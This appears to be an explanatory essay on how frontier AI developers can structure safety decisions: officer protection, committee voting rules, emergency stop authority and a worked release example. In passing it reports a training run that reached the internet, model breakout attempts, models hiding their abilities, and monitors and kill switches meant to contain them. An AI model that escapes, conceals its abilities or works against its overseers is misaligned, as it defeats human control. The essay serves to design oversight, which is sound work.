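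Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether this has happened. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI had described the change as "streamlining" before it sold shares to the public, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The spokesperson added that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper hadn't withdrawn its report when Constantin updated the article on 18 August.

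According to Constantin, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams had taken responsibility for separate subjects. The two accounts disagree over whether the result still counts as a team. Key-person risk depends more on whether anyone besides Jain sees all the evidence together, and on who would do so in Jain's absence. OpenAI answered neither question in its statement. The dispute doesn't show that an officer lost the power to stop a model, since the Preparedness team's original role was to supply evidence, not to decide.

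Turnover was easier to see. Dylan Scandinaro, who led the team, had joined from Anthropic only in February and was moving to work on self-improving AI, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. The previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had also recently left, as had the heads of ethics and forecasting, according to the Financial Times, as cited in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). None of these departures proves that the company punished anyone for an unwelcome view, but an outsider who sees several people leave related posts within a few months has good reason to ask who still remembers why the company refused or delayed earlier models.

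The most direct protection is to require the board's consent before the company dismisses the officer. The rule should also cover cutting the officer's pay, transferring the officer or taking away their staff. Otherwise, the chief executive could use these to get the same result. Requiring consent also makes a poor officer harder to replace, and the board may keep one to avoid a public quarrel. To deal with serious misconduct, the rule could allow immediate suspension, with the deputy taking over until the board meets.

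Anthropic's policy requires board approval to change the RSO's duties, but not to replace the RSO. The policy also commits the company not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. A dismissed RSO could therefore warn the public, but by then someone else would be approving the models.

Board consent also protects the officer less if the people who want the officer gone control the board. Mowshowitz, a commentator, reads Anthropic's share filing to mean that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and can, together with employees, overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). If he is right, requiring the board's or the trust's consent would protect an RSO more reliably from a hasty dismissal than from one that the founders, who include the chief executive, were determined to carry out.

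Direct access to the board lets an officer report pressure before it leads to dismissal. Regular private meetings work better than a right to request one, because requesting a special meeting shows the chief executive that something is wrong. But a chief executive who expects the directors to raise every disagreement may tell the officer less. The board may also end up settling ordinary management disputes it knows little about.

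A fixed term of, say, four years makes it harder to push an officer out quietly, because people would notice an early departure and expect an explanation. But if the chief executive can renew the term, the officer has the same reason to be agreeable as a member of OpenAI's SAG. A single non-renewable term avoids that problem, but the company loses an experienced officer when the term ends. The officer may also still hope for another job at the company, so the board should have to approve any such appointment too.

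## Writing a decision rule that combines an officer and a committee

Protecting an accountable officer from dismissal does little good unless someone has written down what the officer may decide. A company can draft that rule in six steps. The order matters because the right voting threshold for a decision depends on how soon the company needs an answer and whether it could undo a mistake.

### The six drafting steps

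The first step is to list every go/no-go decision the company makes. Release is an obvious one, but others are easy to miss because nobody thinks of them as decisions, such as running a hacking test with weakened safeguards, connecting an internal model to the company's code, or restarting a run after an alarm. One way to find them is to go through the past year's incidents and ask who approved the activity that went wrong. If a team went ahead without anyone's approval, that decision should be added to the list.

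Next, sort the decisions by urgency and by how far the company could reverse them. For an invented developer, the result might look like this:

| Decision | How soon the company needs an answer | Can it undo a mistake? | Who might decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop a run after an alarm | Minutes | Yes, by restarting | Any authorised person, alone |
| Restart a stopped run | Hours or days | Partly | Several people, one from outside the team |
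| Run a test with weakened safeguards | Days | Not if the model escapes | The officer and a second approver |
| Give staff access to a model | Days or weeks | Partly, since the model may already have changed code or data | The officer and a second approver |
| Release a model on the company's own servers | Weeks | Partly, since withdrawing it doesn't undo harm | The officer, with the committee's consent |
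| Publish the weights | Weeks or months | No | The committee and the board |

Urgency here means that harm will follow if nobody acts. A launch date doesn't count, because the company chose it and can move it.

The third step is to name who holds each of the five powers over each decision: supplying evidence, recommending, blocking, deciding and reversing. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, suggested dividing such work according to a model common in other industries. Research and product teams manage the risks of their own work, a separate risk function supports and challenges them, and internal auditors check whether both are doing their jobs. The auditors report to the board, not to management. Under this model, a safety committee that votes on releases shouldn't also audit its own votes.

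In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett argued that auditors could find practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and act as a contact for whistleblowers. He also acknowledged that auditing adds friction, that management can capture the auditors, and that the benefit depends on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practices. This last problem is serious because few people understand both evaluations of hacking ability and corporate controls. Auditors may be most useful outside individual launch decisions. For instance, they could pick ten old approvals and check whether the evidence for each existed on the day someone signed it.

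The fourth step is to set the voting rule, which should require a fixed number of approvals. If a committee of seven can meet with four members and decide by a majority of those present, three people can approve a model. If the rule requires five approvals instead, absences and abstentions don't make approval easier. The number should depend on how much worse wrongly approving a model would be than wrongly stopping one.

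In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier treat how a board votes and whether its decisions bind the company as parts of one design choice. This is sensible because a precise voting threshold matters much less if the officer can ignore the result. They also ask what resources the board needs. A decision rule can specify these as hours of reading time and staff who can rerun a test.

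The fifth step covers disagreement, absence and override. During a disagreement, the safest default is for a new model to wait. The rule also needs a deadline, perhaps five working days, after which the dispute goes to the board, since otherwise it could last for months. The rule should name deputies for absences and specify who may override a refusal, what they must write down, and whom they must tell before the model proceeds. An approval should lapse if the model or its safeguards change, since otherwise a team could get one version approved and release another.

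Finally, the rule should specify what goes in the record and who sees it. The record needs at least the exact model version, the evidence, each vote with its reason, any objection in the objector's own words, and the residual risk the decider accepted. OpenAI has recommended keeping transcripts of AI agents' work in write-once storage, where no one can edit them later, according to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Decision records could go in the same kind of storage. The decider should receive the objections before signing, and the board should receive the whole record soon enough to act on it.

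### Four ways to combine the officer and the committee

In the simplest design, the officer decides after receiving recorded advice. OpenAI's 2025 framework has most of this design, since leadership can approve or reject the recommendations of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), but it doesn't require dissent to be recorded. The officer can act as soon as the evidence is complete, and the board knows whom to question. Advisers may also speak more freely knowing that one objection won't cancel a launch. But the advice can't stop an officer who has already decided, and in that case the record is useful mainly to investigators. A company can strengthen this design by requiring the officer to send written reasons to the board two working days before overruling the committee. This gives the directors time to use their existing power to reverse the decision, without giving anyone a veto.

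A two-key rule gives a second person the power to refuse. Anthropic's joint approval works this way on a strict reading, and OpenAI has proposed a stricter version for training. IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes guidelines from September 2026 under which several senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case for a frontier reinforcement learning run. Each of them could veto the run. The guidelines don't cover internal use or release.

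Two signatures are faster to collect than a committee's votes, and each signer knows that refusing will stop the model. But each may assume the other has read the test report. Having them certify different things helps. The second approver could certify that the evidence supports the claims made about the model, while the officer certifies that the remaining risk is worth accepting.

Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), would go further than OpenAI. He wants many veto points at different levels, ideally including the board and technical staff, so that the power isn't concentrated in one layer of management. He is right that three senior executives may share the same blind spots and incentives. But each extra veto also blocks more safe runs. If three approvers each independently refused a fifth of safe runs, together they would already block about half. A board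 that approves every training run will also find it awkward to investigate one later.

In the third design, the committee can veto a model and the officer can appeal to the board. The veto can stop a determined officer, and the appeal protects the company from a committee that refuses everything. But this design is slower, and it leaves the final decision to directors who may know less about the model than anyone else involved. The rule must make the model wait during the appeal. It should also limit the directors to asking whether the committee misread the evidence or ignored something important, which gives the committee's judgement more weight. If the directors can decide afresh, the officer may treat the committee's review as practice for the appeal.

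A veto also needs to be written into the decision rule itself. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could delay a release until it met certain safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. OpenAI's framework, published seven months later, left that power out, so staff would have described the committee differently depending on which document they relied on.

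The fourth design lets any authorised person stop a model but requires several people to approve a restart, so nobody can outvote a worried specialist in the moment. It works only if restarts are quick, and it can go wrong if people use stops to reopen arguments they have lost. It doesn't settle who may start a model in the first place, so a company needs to pair it with one of the other designs.

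### Who can stop a run at three in the morning

Suppose that stopping a run takes three members of a five-person committee, and that each has a 40% chance of answering the phone within ten minutes. The chance of reaching at least three of them in that time is 32%, compared with 92% for reaching at least one. One person therefore needs standing individual authority to stop a run in an emergency, meaning that the company grants it in writing before any alarm and the holder can use it without asking permission.

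That person should also stop a run on fairly weak evidence. If a needless stop does *C* damage, a missed danger does *H* damage, and the chance that the alarm is real is *p*, stopping is better when *p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*). If a needless stop wastes 2 hours of training and an escape does as much damage as losing 500 hours, the person on call should stop the run whenever *p* is above about 0.4%. Calling a meeting to become more certain would usually be a mistake.

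Under OpenAI's rule from August 2026, its teams have 30 minutes to clear a serious alarm once the alert reaches them. The rule also allows up to 30 minutes between the monitoring system detecting worrying activity and the alert going out. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour even if everyone followed the rule.

The following month, a model that OpenAI was training reached the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reported. But the run continued until someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI admitted that the run hadn't stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". It seems that nobody knew the decision was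 theirs.

OpenAI's September guidelines include pausing a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, IT之家 reports. This works well when an alert is missed, but it wouldn't have stopped the September run, because a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. It would be safer to pause the run unless a named person clears the alert and signs for that decision.

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that can shut off a research job within 35 seconds. Each job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue before producing any output. Once a stop is ordered, this software refuses the job's further requests. The researcher's own program may keep running, but it can't get anything more from the model, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The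 stop therefore doesn't depend on hundreds of different research programs all obeying an instruction. The system is also fail-closed, meaning that every request is refused if Control Room itself goes down, Raj reports.

The 35 seconds start only once a stop has been ordered. In September, most of the two and a half hours passed after a person had seen the alert, and a faster switch doesn't help someone who isn't sure they're allowed to use it. According to The Insider, a Russian news outlet, OpenAI has partly dealt with this by letting the monitor, itself an AI model, order a stop. That removes the hesitation in cases the monitor recognises, but people still need the authority to order a stop in cases it misses. OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used Control Room or how many stops were false alarms, so outsiders can't tell how much work is lost because of this protection.

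A company that wants people to use this authority should list who holds it on each shift, promise not to punish honest mistakes, and keep that promise even when a mistake is expensive. It should also define what counts as an alarm. Mowshowitz argues that a model's attempt to break out should count as an incident even if the safeguards stop it. Counting failed attempts would produce more stops, but they are strong evidence about what the model will try next.

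### Limits on whoever decides

Some protections, such as a safety case, don't depend on whether an officer or a committee decides. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that a safety case applies only to a given context. A case for letting 50 employees use a model therefore doesn't justify giving it to the public. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and that safety cases can inform decisions about internal use.

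If a safety case is required, whoever decides can't approve a model on a general feeling that the tests went well. Someone has to write down each claim, and critics can then attack the weakest one. Software such as Control Room can require an approved case but can't check the argument, so whoever approves the case holds much of the real power.

The people who write a safety case usually want the run to go ahead. To counter this, OpenAI's guidelines make the leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this accountability affects their performance reviews. The guidelines also call for dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that the run has gone badly and explain why. Mowshowitz approves of much of this but worries about arguments that rely on listing risks, presumably because nobody can list a danger they haven't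 thought of.

External review gives the decider evidence from people who don't need the launch to happen. Apollo Research, one of the four organisations now assessing OpenAI's work, has a team of six there for four months. Among other things, the team is examining whether training gave models a reason to work against the company and whether anyone would detect it if they did. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

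Those terms are better than none, but they cover publication, not the decision itself. No published document gives any of the assessors the power to stop a model. Without giving them a veto, a decision rule could give their findings more weight by requiring the decider to read them and answer in writing before signing. The company would have to commission the review early enough to allow time for this.

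A fixed delay limits the decider without any argument or review. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic won't use any model that advances the frontier for research on future models until 14 days after training it. The delay is meant to slow a cycle in which AI systems improve themselves and use the gains to improve further. It covers only that research, so it is narrower than a ban on internal use.

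A fixed delay has the advantage of applying without anyone having to win an argument. An officer who would struggle to justify two weeks of extra testing to an impatient colleague can point to the date. But the length is somewhat arbitrary. Fourteen days may be too long for a modest improvement and far too short for a model that can hide its abilities. The delay is also of little use unless the company plans tests to fill it. Someone still has to judge whether a model advances the frontier, so the rule should name that person and anyone who can waive the delay.

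Anthropic has postponed its next training run until January, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. A condition like that suits the purpose better than a date alone, but it leaves the decision to the people a fixed delay was supposed to bind.

Outsiders could also set some of the limits. In an essay published the same day, OpenAI proposed shared standards under which developers could pass successive capability thresholds only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the company favours basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models. If rivals accepted the same thresholds, an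 officer could refuse a model without losing the market to a competitor. This is still only a proposal, so a company needs its own rule for now.

### One release under four rules

An invented developer plans to release a model called Heron on Friday. Heron is good enough at hacking to need a filter that blocks harmful requests, and the company's standard is that no more than 5% of test attempts may get past the filter. On Monday the testers report these results:

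| Language of the attempts | Attempts | Got past the filter | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% |
| Other languages | 40 | 9 | 22.5% |
| All | 1,040 | 49 | 4.7% |

The committee meets on Tuesday and votes 3–2 for release. The lawyer, the biologist and the head of operations point out that the overall rate meets the standard. The head of security and the lead tester object that it meets the standard only because nearly all the attempts were in English, and that an attacker can choose the language. Only 40 attempts were in other languages, so the true rate for those languages could plausibly be from 12% to 38%, but even 12% is too high. A larger test would take six working days.

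The accountable officer leans towards release. Customers are waiting, most of the committee agrees with her, and the standard doesn't mention languages.

If the officer decides after recorded advice, Heron goes out on Friday. She reads both objections and may find them troubling, but she doesn't have to wait. She doesn't have to warn the board either, because that requirement applies only when she overrules the committee, and here she is following its majority. A better rule would send the board any specialist's written objection, however the committee voted.

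Under a two-key rule, the result depends on who holds the second key. The head of security would refuse, Heron would wait for the larger test, and the lawyer would sign.

If the committee has a veto, whether the release goes ahead depends on the voting threshold. If release needs four approvals, the 3–2 vote blocks it. The officer can appeal on Wednesday, and if the board has five working days to answer, the larger test will finish at about the time the answer is due. If a veto needs three objections, the two objections aren't enough and the release goes ahead.

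Under the last design, the lead tester orders a stop on Thursday. The officer, the head of security and someone from outside the launch team must all agree to lift it, and the head of security refuses, so the stop stays in place. One person has in effect reversed a committee vote. A company that dislikes this could allow stops only on new evidence, but then the lead tester couldn't order this stop, because it isn't based on any.

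| Design | What happens on Friday | What would change the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officer decides after recorded advice | Released | The officer changing her mind |
| Two-key rule, with the head of security as second approver | Held | Giving the second key to the lawyer |
| Committee veto, with four approvals needed | Held, unless the board allows an appeal in time | Requiring three objections for a veto |
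| Any authorised person may stop, several must approve a restart | Held | Allowing stops only on new evidence |

Three of the four designs can produce either result, depending on a detail that a summary of the rule would probably leave out.

Suppose Heron waits. In the larger test, 62 of 400 attempts in other languages (15.5%) get past the filter. Engineers improve the filter, and in a fresh test only 14 of 400 (3.5%) get through. The fix and the new test take eight working days, so the model goes out 17 days late. The delay is worthwhile in this case. But if the first 40 attempts had all used one unusual trick, the larger test might have found a rate of 4%, and the dissenters would have caused a false stop.

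Under the two-key rule, the signed record might read as follows:

| Entry | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | Release Heron, version 7, to all customers on the company's servers |
| Evidence | All three test reports; the lead tester confirms that version 7 is the version tested |
| Committee's advice | Five in favour; the earlier 3–2 vote and both objections attached |
| Remaining doubt | The lead tester notes that the tests covered 11 languages and that customers use many more |
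| Officer's answer | Outside testers will cover 12 more languages within 30 days |
| Residual risk accepted | Up to about 1 in 25 harmful hacking requests may get past the filter |
| Condition | Return to the previous model if the rate in any tested language rises above 5% |
| Who can stop it | The engineer on call, the head of security or the lead tester, each acting alone |
| Signatures | The head of security, for the evidence; the officer, for the residual risk |
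| Lapses | If the model or the filter changes, or after 30 days without a release |

The company should also correct its standard so that the 5% limit applies to each language separately. Otherwise the next committee will have the same argument.

### A checklist for judging a rule

A good way to test a rule is to give two people an awkward case like Heron's and ask each what would happen on Friday. If they disagree, the wording needs more work. These questions help to find the problem:

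1. Who approves a test with weakened safeguards, and could a new employee find that out from the text?
2. Who can stop a run at three in the morning without asking anyone, and who can restart it?
3. Does a new model wait if the committee never meets or a signer doesn't reply?
4. How many approvals does a model need, and does the number stay the same when members are absent?
5. Does each signer certify something specific, or could both be relying on the other?
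6. Does a specialist's written objection reach the decider and the board even if the specialist lost the vote?
7. If the officer's reason for going ahead changes, does the committee get to answer the new reason first?
8. Who can waive a standard or a waiting period, and does that person also have a launch date to meet?
9. Does an approval lapse when the model or its safeguards change?
10. Could an auditor work out a year later what the decider knew on the day of signing?
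11. When did someone last refuse a model, and do they still have the power to refuse one?
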